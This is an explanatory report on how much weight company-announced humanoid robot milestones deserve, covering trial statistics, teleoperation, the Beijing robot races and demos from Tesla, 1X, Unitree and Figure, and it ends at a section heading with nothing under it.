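# How reliable company-reported robotics milestones are as indicators of humanoid capability progress

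## What a humanoid milestone claims, and what would make it evidence

A humanoid robot has a roughly human body plan, usually with two arms and two legs, though some makers mount the upper body on a wheeled base. The companies that build humanoids hope to sell them for work in factories, warehouses and homes. A milestone is any result or target that a company publicly announces and presents as a step forward, such as a race time, a video of a new skill, a contract with a car maker or a date for mass production.

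Nearly all the public evidence about what humanoids can do comes from the companies that make them. James Vincent, a journalist who toured humanoid factories for *Harper's Magazine*, said in Science Friday's *What's The Reality Behind The Humanoid Robot Hype?* (2025) that perhaps a dozen or so humanoids from US companies were working in factories. He could give only an order of magnitude because the companies don't talk about it much. Almost a year later, in the Bloomberg column *These Humanoid Robots Will Bring Clarity to All the Hype* (2026), Thomas Black still found it hard to tell what the robots could really do. Rivière and Denain, who rate robots task by task for the research group Epoch AI, find impressive demonstrations much easier to come by than a precise picture of real-world ability.

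A company can mislead without saying anything false. A robot that completes a task one time in ten has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty takes, and the company can post genuine footage of only a successful take. *Tesla Demonstrated its Optimus Robot* (2024), a blog post that draws on an interview with the roboticist Christian Hubicki, lists other common practices in robot demonstrations, including sped-up playback and hidden human operators. Viewers can also be misled by their own instincts. Karol Hausman, a co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, told the newsletter Understanding AI that people, Hausman included, are poor judges of progress in robotics, because a robot can perform acrobatics that would be very difficult for a human, yet have great trouble picking up a Coke can.

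### Basic terms

The International Organization for Standardization's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021) defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy" that moves about, handles things or positions them. Many arguments over humanoid videos are about how much autonomy the robot has.

A robot's policy is the program that turns its sensor readings into movements, and today it is usually a trained neural network. Sergey Levine, another co-founder of Physical Intelligence, describes one in Automated's *Sergey Levine on Why Real-World Data Will Define Physical AI* (2026). It takes in camera images and outputs a list of about 38 numbers, enough for the most complicated robot the company has controlled. For a simpler robot, zeros fill the unused places. A vision-language-action model is a policy that also takes a spoken or written instruction. Gao, Gautam and colleagues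 (2026), in their survey *Physical AI*, describe such models as connecting visual and linguistic knowledge to a robot's actions.

A robot may also move without any such policy. In pre-programmed motion it follows a fixed set of instructions, as robots often do when they dance. In teleoperation a person controls it, often through a headset or a motion-capture suit. A robot is autonomous when nobody controls its movements during the task. One machine can combine these modes, for instance by keeping its own balance while a person steers its arms. Teleoperation is a normal part of training. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) trained all the policies in their experiments on teleoperated demonstrations. A company that trains this way will therefore have recordings of its robot doing the task it hopes to automate while a person controls it.

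An intervention is any moment when a person pauses, resets, corrects or takes over the robot. Some are as slight as an instruction. Levine describes people telling a robot to put a plate in the drying rack instead of the dishwasher. After a more physical failure, he describes them taking over the controls to demonstrate the correction.

A trial is one attempt at a task from a set starting state, scored by a rule that the testers fixed in advance. The success rate is the number of successful trials divided by all trials attempted. A zero-shot test uses a room or objects absent from the training data, although the robot may have trained on the task itself. It tests generalization, which means keeping performance when objects, rooms or tasks differ from those in training. Outsiders can rarely verify that the room or objects were absent from the training data. Gao and colleagues point out that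 even an "unseen cup" may resemble cups in the large datasets on which developers first train their models.

### Once, reliably, and somewhere new

A film of a robot washing a plate might support the claim that the robot washed a plate once, that it washes plates reliably, or that it can do so in kitchens absent from its training. Levine distinguishes these claims in *Sergey Levine*, a Peterman Post interview about the state of humanoid robotics. He says acrobatic shows are exciting but typically rehearsed, which differs from "doing a task every time reliably in any home". He calls generalization "a property of many trials, not of one trial". Footage that demonstrates it can look dull, because the achievement is working with an object or in a room that the robot has never encountered. Levine considers this harder than a backflip that the robot has practised millions of times.

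Levine has a stake in the matter because Physical Intelligence develops general-purpose policies. The company's announcement of one such policy, *π0.5* (2025), also ranks generalization above agility as the field's biggest challenge. But people elsewhere in the industry make the same distinction. Vincent credits Nvidia's director of robotics with the phrase "blind gymnast" for a robot that backflips perfectly but cannot adapt to its surroundings.

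A single success is weak evidence that a robot can do a task reliably. If a robot succeeds in all of *n* independent trials, Gao and colleagues give the 95% upper bound on its true failure rate as 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large. For one trial, the bound is 95%, so a single success is compatible with a robot that fails nineteen times in twenty. Twenty straight successes lower the bound to 13.9%, and fifty lower it to 5.8%. To show a failure rate below 1%, a company would need about 300 trials without a failure. These bounds assume that the company reports every trial, so a success selected from several attempts doesn't support even the 95% bound.

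Gao and colleagues point out that new episodes with the same kitchen, objects and camera setup do not establish generalization beyond those conditions. For a claim about kitchens in general, the most important number is how many kitchens the company tried. A robot can also be reliable without being general, like a welding arm that repeats one job all day and can do no other. A household policy might have the opposite problem, making a sensible attempt in any kitchen but failing in half of them.

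### Six questions

Six questions help establish which of these claims an announcement supports: who controlled the robot, how many attempts it made, how the company defined success, which conditions the company held fixed, how fast the robot worked, and who checked the result.

Autonomy is usually a matter of degree. Physical Intelligence once ran a robot at an espresso machine for 13 hours, and when it spilled coffee grounds, it fetched a cloth and wiped them up. When asked whether the robot did this by itself, Levine said a person updated its instructions about every five minutes and gave the command to clean the machine. So the policy produced the movements, but a person made some of the decisions about what to do next. If a company announces only that a robot was "autonomous", it could mean this arrangement or one with no human involvement. Gao and colleagues ask testers to record separately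 the tasks a robot finishes on the first attempt, after retrying, and with help.

Company announcements often omit the number of attempts behind a result, and so do many academic papers. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, reviewed 113 papers on robot hands that learn their skills and found that only 70 stated how many trials they ran. Among the papers that gave a figure for each task or condition, the most common was ten. *RoboLab* (2026), a benchmark that tests policies in simulation, reports that a success rate near 50% is uncertain by about 30 percentage points either way over ten trials, and by about 10 points over 100 trials. Readers therefore need the trial count to judge a reported success rate, even though omitting it is common.

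Whether a robot is judged to have succeeded can depend on who scores the attempt and which criterion they use. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recall three members of their team watching a robot pour ice from a cup into a sink, hesitate over the table, then put the cup down and tip it over. Two scored the attempt a failure and one a success. Abuelsamen found 98 papers that stated a success criterion, and no two criteria were the same. In one paper, a grasp counted as successful if the hand held the object 10 centimetres above the table for 20 seconds; in another, half a second in simulation was enough. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend writing a detailed rule before the test and having someone else do the scoring.

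The conditions testers hold fixed can affect a success rate as much as the policy does. When Kress-Gazit and colleagues compared two policies for folding a T-shirt, they started each from the same five arrangements, and the policies succeeded 72% and 80% of the time. Both policies succeeded every time from three of the arrangements and mostly failed from another. A team that happened to use only the three easy arrangements could truthfully have reported 100% for both. Objects, lighting and camera positions can have similar effects, so a success rate means little without a description of the test conditions.

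To judge a robot's speed, viewers need to know whether the video plays in real time and how long the robot takes to finish the whole job, including retries and any human help. Without a time limit, a success rate can rise just because the robot had longer to try again. For commercial work, the relevant comparison is with a person doing the same job, because a robot that never fails may still be too slow to be worth buying.

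### Who checked

A company statement is the least-checked kind of evidence, because the company ran the test, scored it and decided whether to publish. It can still be informative, particularly if it includes trial counts and failures, because others can more easily refute a precise claim later.

Uncut public footage leaves fewer of those decisions to the company. Viewers can count the failures and time the work, and a livestream prevents the company from picking the best take. But Gao and colleagues warn that software that scores robots from video cannot detect help that people give off camera. Human viewers cannot detect it either. The company has usually also chosen the task and arranged the room.

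A customer or an auditor who confirms a milestone has access that the public lacks. A customer can see the robots on days when nobody is filming, and can count what they produce. But Vincent cautions that clients, like makers, have an interest in boasting about how futuristic the technology is. An auditor can establish sales and revenue from a company's accounts, but can learn little from them about how often a robot drops a box. Black expects a stock-market listing to help. Agility Robotics, an American humanoid maker, went public in November 2026 and will give investors quarterly updates on demand, along with commentary on how its robots compare with human workers and on safety or mechanical problems. Management still writes that commentary, though securities law penalises false statements in it.

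The strongest check is a test run by outsiders, in which someone other than the maker chooses the tasks, operates the robot and scores the result. When testers compare several policies, Kress-Gazit and colleagues advise alternating between them in one session without telling the evaluator which policy is running. Stronger checking makes a claim more credible but no broader, so a successful outside test of one task in one room doesn't show that the robot can do other tasks or work in other places.

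### Measuring the pace

A milestone shows how well a robot performed on one date. Measuring its rate of progress requires results from the same task, measured the same way, on at least two dates. A robot that folds shirts in spring and sorts parcels in autumn has gained a skill, but the two results don't show how fast it is improving because they can't be compared on a common scale.

Keeping the measurement the same is difficult even for researchers who try. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested a shirt-folding policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 trials. When they tested it again from the same starting arrangements after the laboratory was reorganised, it failed all eight trials. If its true success rate had still been 65%, eight straight failures would occur by chance only about once in 4,400 such tests, so something in the surroundings had almost certainly changed. If the two sessions had come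 in the opposite order, a company could have reported a jump from 0% to 65% with no improvement in the policy.

Small samples can also create the appearance of progress or hide real progress. Abuelsamen notes that with twenty trials each, two methods whose success rates are twenty points apart are not statistically distinguishable, and the same is true of one robot tested on two dates. Gao and colleagues estimate that telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes roughly 356 trials for each. Overall success rates on broad, standardised tests can be more reliable. *RoboDojo* (2026), a benchmark with a real-robot section, tested three policies on the same 18 physical tasks in three separate rounds. Across rounds, the overall success rates had a standard deviation of at most 1.3 percentage points, though several individual tasks varied more. If a protocol's results vary that little, a ten-point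 gain in the overall rate between two dates would be hard to dismiss as noise.

Two dates give only an average rate, and a claim that progress is speeding up needs at least a third. Extrapolating from that rate also calls for caution because, in Levine's view, robotics has not reached the stage where models improve by a predictable amount each month, and developers are still working out which methods to scale up.

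Humanoid companies publicize races, acrobatics on stage, short videos of new skills, factory deployments, long unattended runs and new control models. They also publish delivery dates and production counts, which are more about what a company plans or builds than what its robots can do.

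## Running and acrobatics: the Beijing half marathon and Unitree's stage shows

In races, unlike most humanoid milestones, someone other than the robot's maker sets the task and keeps the time. Beijing held half marathons for humanoids in April 2025 and April 2026, and multi-sport games in August of both years. Several events therefore have results a year apart, which is rare for humanoid milestones.

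### The 2025 half marathon

The first race, on 19 April 2025, covered the standard 21.1 kilometres in E-Town, a technology district in the south of Beijing. According to the Beijing Municipal Government's *World's First Humanoid Robot Half Marathon Kicks off in Beijing* (2025), 20 teams took part and a robot called Tiangong Ultra won in 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds. Bloomberg's *China’s first robot marathon runners trip, emit smoke, fall apart* (2025) counts 21 robots, four of which finished within the four-hour limit. Caixin Global's *Beijing’s Half-Marathon Robots Prove to be Also-Rans. But They’ll Be Back* (2025) reports six finishers, probably including robots that finished after the limit.

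Five of the six teams that finished the half marathon replaced their robot during the race, according to Caixin Global. TechNode's *Beijing hosts world's first half marathon for humanoid robots* (2025) reports that teams could change batteries, or switch to a backup robot for a 10-minute penalty. Tiangong Ultra had its batteries changed three times and fell once. Another team used three substitute robots and lost more than an hour in penalties, which implies that the penalties averaged more than 10 minutes each. Bloomberg reports that this team complained of a rule change.

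People also did most of the steering. Tiangong Ultra followed a runner who wore a signalling device on his lower back. Operators with joysticks ran beside most of the other robots, and some held their robots on leashes. Bloomberg does not describe any robot that navigated on its own. A Unitree G1 fell at the starting line, and Unitree, one of China's best-known humanoid makers, said a client had entered it without using Unitree's algorithms. A robot's brand therefore does not reliably show whose software is being tested.

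### The 2026 half marathon

More than 100 teams entered the second race, on 19 April 2026. Lightning, a robot built by the Chinese phone maker Honor, won in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Who is Winner?* (2026). The human record is 57 minutes and 20 seconds. Lightning hit a barricade and fell during the final sprint, and staff had to adjust it before it could finish, according to China Daily's *Honor robots claim top 3 spots at Beijing half marathon*.

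About 38% of the entries navigated autonomously and people piloted the rest remotely, according to organisers' figures in Scientific American's *A robot ran a half marathon faster than a human* (2026). Honor's robots took the first three places, and China Daily (2026) reports that all three steered themselves. The rules still allowed people to intervene with autonomous entries in four defined situations (Li, 2026), and support crews followed the robots along the course.

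The municipal government's account doesn't give the number of finishers, or how many robots and batteries the teams swapped. These figures exist, because a judge in a golf cart followed each robot and logged its battery swaps and penalties. Without them, readers can't compare the 2026 completion rate with that of 2025, when six of 20 finished. The best available evidence on reliability is the judgement of Alan Fern, a computer scientist at Oregon State University who trains two-legged robots. He told Scientific American that many of the 2025 robots broke, while the 2026 robots were fast and held together.

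### What changed in a year

The winner's average speed rose from 7.9 to 25.1 kilometres an hour, a factor of 3.2. Different organisations built the two winners, so the increase shows how much the best entry improved and is weak evidence of progress in any one robot. The field also grew about fivefold, and the best of 100 entries tends to beat the best of 20 even if the typical entry is no better.

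Fern attributes the gain to engineering and investment, not a scientific advance. Yanran Ding, a roboticist at the University of Michigan, considers heat management the bigger feat. Motors could already drive a robot fast over short distances, but they overheated over long ones. To cool them, Honor adapted a liquid-cooling system from its phones.

Several changes to the race complicate the comparison. In 2026 the organisers multiplied the times of remotely controlled robots by 1.2, so such a robot had to finish in about 42 minutes to beat Lightning, and the official winner was not necessarily the fastest robot. China Daily reports that the organisers had also added curves and slopes, so the gain in speed would understate the robots' improvement. Operators now had to stay in vehicles, under rules that the Beijing Municipal Government (2025) had announced. This removed a limit on speed, since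 no human runner could have kept up with Lightning for the whole distance. It probably made little difference to the comparison between winners, because Tiangong Ultra's top speed in 2025 was 12 kilometres an hour.

The shift towards autonomy is harder to interpret. The 1.2 multiplier gave teams a reason to enter autonomous robots, and the organisers offered each team help mapping the course. Qianxun's *From Remote Control to Full Autonomy* (2026), a statement by the race's positioning supplier, claims that more than two-thirds of the autonomous teams used its equipment, which uses satellites to locate a robot to within centimetres. Qianxun has an interest in reporting a high figure, but any robot with a map and an accurate position has much less to work out than one in an unfamiliar street. Fern compares the achievement to early self-driving cars that could follow a lane, and would be more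 interested to see a robot cross a crowded market in a new place. Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot vacuum maker iRobot, calls the race "a stupid publicity stunt".

The rate of improvement cannot last, because another proportional gain of the same size would have a humanoid running a half marathon at 80 kilometres an hour. The Beijing Municipal Government's *2027 Beijing E-Town Humanoid Robot Half Marathon Opens Global Registration* (2026) sets the next race for 18 April 2027, which will add a third year of results.

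### The World Humanoid Robot Games

The World Humanoid Robot Games provide shorter races for comparison. The 2025 results below come from The Robot Report, Yu's *Humanoid Robots Sprint in Beijing* (2025), and Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?* (2026), which also gives the 2026 results.

| Event | Leading result, 2025 | Leading result, 2026 | Gain | Human record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half marathon | 2:40:42 | 50:26 | 3.2 times | 57:20 |
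| 1,500 m | 6:34.40 | 2:21.6 | 2.8 times | 3:26.0 |
| 400 m | 1:28.03 | 38.15 s | 2.3 times | 43.03 s |
| 100 m | about 20 s | 8.64 s | about 2.3 times | 9.58 s |
| Standing high jump | 0.95 m | 2.88 m | 3.0 times | 2.45 m, with a run-up |

In the running events the gain is larger over longer distances, which fits Ding's view that cooling had been the obstacle.

The way the robots were controlled also changed between 2025 and 2026. In 2025, people steered the Unitree robots that won the 400 and 1,500 metres. Unitree's chief executive, Wang Xingxing, said in Yicai's *Unitree, Beijing Android Center Shine at First 'Robot Olympics'* that the company used a remote controller to get the most out of the robot. In the 100 metres, a self-steering Tiangong Ultra crossed the line third but won because the organisers multiplied autonomous robots' times by 0.8. For 2026, they restricted the 100 metres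 to fully autonomous robots (Beijing Municipal Government, 2026). The sprint therefore shows progress in speed and autonomy, although the robots only had to run down a straight track.

The sprinting robots had also become less humanlike. Scott Walter, who researches robotics companies for an investment fund, told Live Science that the builders had removed hands, wrists and other joints to save weight. The robots could accelerate in a straight line but not stop without crashing. After the 100-metre final, several hit a padded barrier and some gave off sparks, according to the Associated Press' *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly* (2026). Staff carried almost all the runners away on stretchers.

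CP24's *Robots can outrun humans but can they plug in a cable* (2026) also counts 21 contests based on practical work at the 2026 Games. In one, robots had 30 minutes to charge three vehicles and put the connectors back, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games Conclude* (2026). Another test required robots to find a fire extinguisher and use firefighting equipment designed for people. eWeek's *23 Humanoid Robot Teams Test Firefighting Skills* reports that three of the 23 teams finished. Rain and changing light made objects hard for the robots to recognise, and one of the three finishers needed a second attempt to line up with the extinguisher. Tiangong's entry completed one of the three stages. At the same Games, Tiangong Ultra robots beat the human records at 100, 400 and 1,500 metres.

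### How a robot learns to run

Fern and Jonathan Hurst, a robotics professor at Oregon State and co-founder of Agility Robotics, helped build Cassie, a two-legged robot that ran five kilometres outdoors in 2021. They had trained it in a physics simulator, and Scientific American reports that the same technique probably underlies robots like Lightning. The race results don't include Honor's training details, but Figure, an American humanoid maker, describes its own version of the technique in *Introducing Helix 02*. The company's balance network, System 0, replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code.

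Training begins with recordings of people moving. Figure used more than 1,000 hours of them. Human limbs differ from the robot's in length and range of motion, so engineers first convert each recording into joint positions the robot can adopt, a step called retargeting.

The network is then trained in simulation to make a robot reproduce the recordings, using a trial-and-error method called reinforcement learning. The network takes in the state of the robot's joints and the motion of its body, and outputs a command for each joint. At first the robot falls over. A scoring rule gives the network higher rewards for staying close to the recorded motion, and the training program adjusts the network to make highly rewarded commands more likely. Because the recordings show good movement, Figure's engineers did not have to write separate scoring rules for walking, turning, crouching and reaching.

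Figure trains in more than 200,000 simulated environments at once, where falls damage nothing. Even if each ran no faster than real time, an hour of training would provide almost 23 years of practice.

No simulator matches a real robot exactly, so engineers vary the physics from one simulated robot to the next. They commonly change the floor's friction, the weight of body parts, the strength of the motors and the delay before a command takes effect. A network that works across the whole range has a good chance of working on the real robot, whose values should fall within that range. Figure calls its randomisation extensive but doesn't list what it varied.

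Engineers then copy the trained network to the physical robot. Figure reports that System 0 was trained entirely in simulation and transferred directly. The network has about 10 million parameters, far fewer than a large language model, and issues commands 1,000 times a second. A second network, which uses cameras, sends it new target positions for the joints 200 times a second, so System 0 can correct the robot's balance about five times between targets. Figure's account doesn't include how often the robot falls, so outsiders can't tell how reliable the controller is.

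### Unitree at the Spring Festival Gala

In February 2026 Unitree's robots performed a martial-arts routine with human performers at the Spring Festival Gala, China's televised new year show. The robots spun, jumped and did backflips in sync. Understanding AI contrasts this with the 2025 show, in which Unitree's robots walked stiffly and waved handkerchiefs, and notes that nobody teleoperated the dance moves.

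Choreographers set the moves and timing of such a routine in advance. Figure claims that most humanoids that jump or dance replay motions planned offline, with limited feedback, and fail if a contact doesn't happen as planned. Figure was promoting a rival approach and did not name Unitree, but a fixed plan is a sensible way to synchronise a dance.

The robot still has to balance in real time. No two landings are identical, because the motors warm up, the battery drains and a foot may come down slightly off its mark. A robot that replayed a fixed list of motor commands would soon fall. A balance controller measures how far the body is from the planned pose and adjusts the joints to bring it back. Doing this during a backflip takes powerful motors and good training, and the performance is sound evidence of both.

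Viewers of the broadcast cannot tell how often the robots fell in rehearsal, whether they could repeat the routine on carpet or wet pavement, or whether they would have noticed a performer who stepped into their path. The performers' safety may have depended entirely on everyone staying in their planned positions. Comparing the performance with the one in 2025 also doesn't measure progress, because Unitree staged two different routines, and the earlier one may have been easier than what its robots could already do.

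### Why handling objects is harder

Walking is well suited to training in simulation because engineers have to model little besides the robot, whose dimensions and weights they know. Brian Machado, the chief executive of the robotics company Bracket Bot, told Understanding AI that "the floor doesn't do anything." Engineers can imitate many floors by varying friction and slope. Handling objects is harder to simulate because a pillow, a bag of chips and a glass of water each respond differently when a robot picks them up, and some change shape. Engineers can't turn a simulated pillow into a backpack with buckles through similar adjustments, so they have to model each kind of object and how it behaves under a robot's fingers.

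Copying human motion also helps a robot less with handling objects than with walking, where the motion is nearly the whole task. A hand can reproduce a person's movement perfectly and still miss a jar that is two centimetres out of place. The robot must find the object and often feel it as well. System 0 works without cameras, whereas the network that directs Figure's hands uses cameras in the head and palms, and fingertip sensors that can detect a force of three grams. A simulator for that network would have to produce realistic images and touch as well as realistic movement. Mistakes in handling objects are also harder to correct, because a robot can recover from a poor step with the next one but cannot undo a dropped glass.

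Robots' success at handling objects falls sharply as tasks come to resemble housework. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reports figures from Stanford University's AI Index. The best method succeeded 89.4% of the time on RLBench, a set of controlled tasks in simulation. On BEHAVIOR-1K, which simulates realistic household activities, the best team fully completed 12.4% of tasks. Neither test scores walking or running, so these figures don't directly measure the gap between locomotion and manipulation.

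### What a human shape suggests

In Ars Technica's *The skeptic’s guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* (2026), Hurst warns that people who see a humanoid dance wrongly assume it can do everything a person who dances could do. They would not assume this of a robot arm performing the same dance. Hurst adds that many start-ups exploit the assumption to raise money.

The assumption is reasonable for people, because anyone who can do a backflip has handled objects since infancy and can almost certainly open a door. But a robot trained to track a backflip has learned nothing about doors. Brooks similarly argues that people mistake a machine's performance at one thing for general competence. Hurst's company sells humanoids for warehouse work, so it benefits commercially from a standard that discounts acrobatics, but the sprinters without hands and the firefighting results still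 support the warning.

The athletic gains still matter, though. Fern told WIRED, as quoted by ZME Science, that until about five years ago roboticists didn't really know how to make robots walk reliably. A humanoid also needs good balance to carry things. Figure points out that lifting an object shifts the robot's balance and each step changes what it can reach. Better cooling lets a robot spend more of its time working. Reyk Knuhtsen of the research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that a year or two ago a Unitree G1 could carry a light box for about five minutes before it needed 30 to 60 minutes to cool. The current version works for five to 15 minutes and rests for ten. By those figures, the share of time it can work has risen from roughly a tenth to between a third and three-fifths.

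It is unclear how much of the racing technology will reach working robots. Du Xiaodi, an engineer at Honor, suggests in PBS's *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half marathon defeating the human world record* (2026) that Lightning's liquid cooling and structural reliability could carry over to industry. Its small arms and light upper body, which help it run, would be less useful there. Ding thinks hardware is no longer the limit and engineers can now concentrate on algorithms. Walter disagrees about hands, saying a dexterous and robust one is "still elusive". Some companies avoid the problem of balance by using wheels, which keep a robot upright if the power fails but can't climb stairs.

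Hurst regards the 2026 half marathon as a turning point in global interest, because teams around the world can now reproduce Cassie's approach at a fraction of the cost. Agility has spent much of the past two years getting its humanoid, Digit, to work safely in a warehouse. Hurst told the Associated Press that true progress will be measured in hours of autonomous, economically valuable work in warehouses and factories.

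## Short videos and unseen operators: Tesla's Optimus, 1X's NEO and Figure's apple clip

Races reveal little about how well a robot handles objects. Companies mostly present that skill in short videos and staged appearances, where robots fold laundry, hand out drinks or tidy a kitchen. Spectators at the 2025 half marathon could see the operators running beside the robots, but people watching a video may be unable to tell whether an operator is standing just outside the frame or wearing a headset in another room.

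### Optimus, 2021 to 2025

Tesla announced its humanoid, now called Optimus, in August 2021. Tangermann recounts in *Google DeepMind Partner Posts Video of Fake Humanoid Robot* that an actor in a black and white bodysuit danced onto the stage, and that Tesla was nowhere near having a robot to show. Gizmodo's *Robot Makers Try to Reassure Public They’re Legit* argues that the costume at least fooled nobody. Tesla was announcing a plan, so there was no robot capability for outsiders to verify.

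In January 2024 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, posted a video of Optimus folding a shirt. Viewers noticed a hand repeatedly entering the frame, which Gizmodo identifies as that of a person operating the robot from just off-screen. Musk wrote soon afterwards that Optimus could not yet do this autonomously. The clip therefore shows only that Optimus's arms and hands could fold a shirt when a person controlled them.

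Optimus robots danced, served guests and chatted with them at Tesla's "We, Robot" event in October 2024. The robots relied heavily on human teleoperators, and Tesla did not explicitly tell the public, according to Electrek's *Tesla Optimus robot takes a suspicious tumble in new demo*. The Japanese case file *テスラが人型ロボットOptimusの遠隔操作によるデモを自律動作であるかのように披露した*, from 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう, records that several news organisations established through their own reporting that the robots were remotely controlled, and that investors and analysts called the presentation dishonest or misleading. Some guests may have learned of it that night, since Roaming Pigs' blog post *The Human Inside Every Humanoid Robot* mentions an Optimus whose voice told people that it was "assisted by a human".

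In October 2025, Musk told investors that nobody was controlling an Optimus robot when it performed kung fu with the actor Jared Leto at a film premiere. He also described another kung-fu demonstration as "AI, not tele-operated". Outsiders cannot confirm either claim from the footage. Even if both are true, they are weak evidence that Optimus can handle unfamiliar situations, because a robot can perform a rehearsed routine without an operator, as Unitree's robots did at the Spring Festival Gala.

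In December 2025 an Optimus handed out water bottles at a Tesla store in Miami, at an event called "Autonomy Visualized". A visitor's video shows its hands moving too quickly and knocking bottles to the ground. The robot loses its balance, raises both hands to its face as if pulling something off its head, and falls backwards. Electrek infers that an operator took off a virtual-reality headset while still connected to the robot, which copied the gesture. This is plausible because Tesla has trained Optimus with such headsets. But the video doesn't show an operator, and the raised hands could have another cause, such as an automatic response to losing balance. Electrek quotes no explanation from Tesla.

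By the end of 2025, Tesla had a robot that could fold cloth and hand out bottles, at least with a person's help. How quickly Optimus was gaining autonomy is much less clear, because outsiders would need to know how much of the work operators did at each event, and none of these appearances came with a figure.

### NEO and Expert Mode

1X, a Norwegian-American company based in Palo Alto, was more open about its operators. In October 2025 it began taking orders for NEO, a 30-kilogram humanoid for the home. Customers could pay a $200 deposit towards the $20,000 price or a $499 monthly subscription, according to Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*.

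1X told customers that NEO would work autonomously by default, and that they could schedule a company expert to guide it through any chore it did not know. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* describes this "Expert Mode". The customer lists the harder chores and chooses when the sessions take place. During a session, a person wearing a Quest 3 headset teleoperates NEO, and 1X uses the recordings to train the robot's neural network.

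The more chores NEO can do on its own, the less help it needs, but at launch reviewers saw almost no evidence that it could do any. Fortune (2025) reports that NEO did none of its tasks autonomously in a test with a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, and that it sometimes fell over. Customers would need an operator for anything as complicated as vacuuming or cleaning a bathroom. *The NEO Robot*, a personal blog post, says NEO looked limited in the published videos even with a person in control. If so, better software alone may not be enough, because the robot's body or the operator's controls also limited it.

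A remote operator also sees what the robot's cameras see inside a customer's home. *The NEO Robot* lists the protections 1X promised, including scheduled sessions, areas the robot may not enter and visible signals. It still calls for 1X to be much clearer with buyers about letting a stranger work remotely in their homes.

People who only saw the launch video had less information than buyers. 1X's post of the video on X drew 69 million impressions, and the post's text did not mention who or what was controlling the robot, according to Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026). An impression is counted each time the post appears on someone's screen, so probably far fewer people watched the video.

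Since then 1X has published more about NEO's hardware than about its autonomy. In July 2026 it presented tendon-driven hands that resist water, sense touch and control their grip force. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, considers them impressive but says NEO still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores. Mielnik expected NEO to reach American homes towards the end of 2026, with operators controlling it at first. In October, Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) described the robot as already on sale but still controlled by an operator in a headset, while Mchunu (2026), in *1X NEO Review (2026)*, still called it a pre-order product. It is unclear how many customers, if any, have received one.

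### The case for teleoperation

Teleoperation is a reasonable way to test a robot's hardware. A person already knows how to fold a shirt, so if the robot folds it under that person's control, its hands, joints and motors are good enough for the job, and the remaining work is to write or train the software. A failure is harder to interpret because the operator may not be able to feel the cloth or may be working with a delay. After the "We, Robot" event, an Nvidia executive argued that the technical progress deserved praise even if people had been controlling the robots.

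Software is widely thought to be a harder problem than hardware. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can't Survive in the Real World* attributes the scarcity of general-purpose robots to machines' lack of the physical intuition people gain through experience, not to a lack of hardware. If that is right, a teleoperated demonstration leaves out the most important part of the problem.

Teleoperation can also help solve that problem by producing training data. The operator watches through the robot's cameras and moves, and the robot copies the movements. A computer records each camera image together with the command the operator gave at that moment. Engineers then train a policy to predict the command from the image, and adjust it whenever its prediction differs from the operator's command. After enough examples, the policy can issue the commands itself.

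Operating the robots is repetitive work. Fernando Flores, profiled in the Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026), can spend eight hours a day using a robot to pour the same cup of coffee. If each pour took a minute, a day's work would yield 480 recordings of one task. Even the largest companies are short of data. In October 2026, Musk said Tesla lacked training data for Optimus and needed 10,000 to 20,000 robots practising in an "Optimus Academy" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Musk says training Tesla’s Optimus robots is like raising a toddler*).

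A company that openly uses remote operators could show its progress by publishing how many minutes of human control its robots need per hour of work. At 60 minutes, the robot saves no labour and only lets the worker do the job from somewhere else. If the figure fell to 30 and then to 10 on the same chores, outsiders could see how fast autonomy was growing. 1X should be able to get most of the records needed from its scheduled sessions.

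### The apple dispute

During 2026 Musk began criticizing other companies' demonstrations. In July he told investors that viral humanoid videos were either scripted or remotely controlled, and that no humanoid could yet do general tasks, according to IT之家's *马斯克：当前网络爆红的人形机器人演示都是远程遥控或剧本* (2026). In October he added that a robot with real AI must cope with situations it has not seen before, according to 中国蓝新闻's *马斯克称演示机器人是预编排不是真AI* (2026).

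At the TomorrowX summit on 18 November, he gave the example of a robot that might pick up an apple from a table but might no longer find it if someone moved the table. Five days later Brett Adcock, the chief executive of Figure, posted a 41-second video in reply. 快科技's *马斯克质疑机器人全靠摆拍！对手不服气* (2026) describes the sequence. A Figure 03 robot picks up an apple on command and puts it back. A person moves the table and asks for the apple again. The robot walks to the table's new position and picks it up. Adcock called the performance "zero shot and fully autonomous", as Modern Robotics' *Leader spotlight* (2026) reports.

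If Adcock's description is accurate, the clip shows that Musk's example does not apply to all humanoids. A robot that had only stored the apple's coordinates would have reached for the old position. Figure 03 had to find the table again, walk to it and re-aim its hand. The clip does not refute Musk's broader charge that most humanoid demonstrations are staged, because it is only one demonstration. Müller, in *Figure AI*, finds the charge somewhat ironic, given Tesla's own history.

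Musk had not specified when the table would move, and Müller points out that he might have meant while the robot was reaching. In Figure's clip the table moved between two commands, which is an easier test. The robot could have looked once after the second command, planned its movement and carried it out without looking again. If the table moved during the reach, the robot would have to keep comparing the positions of its hand and the apple and correcting its movement. The camera-guided network in Figure's Helix system updates its targets often enough that the company's robots may well be able to do this, but the clip doesn't show them doing it.

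Adcock says the robot had no training for this scenario, but a "zero-shot" robot may still have practised picking up fruit and approaching tables. Such practice would be legitimate, and the clip would then test whether the robot can still perform a familiar skill after a change of position. 快科技 notes that outsiders cannot verify the claim of full autonomy. Musk has promised an unstaged Optimus demonstration.

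### The arithmetic of selection

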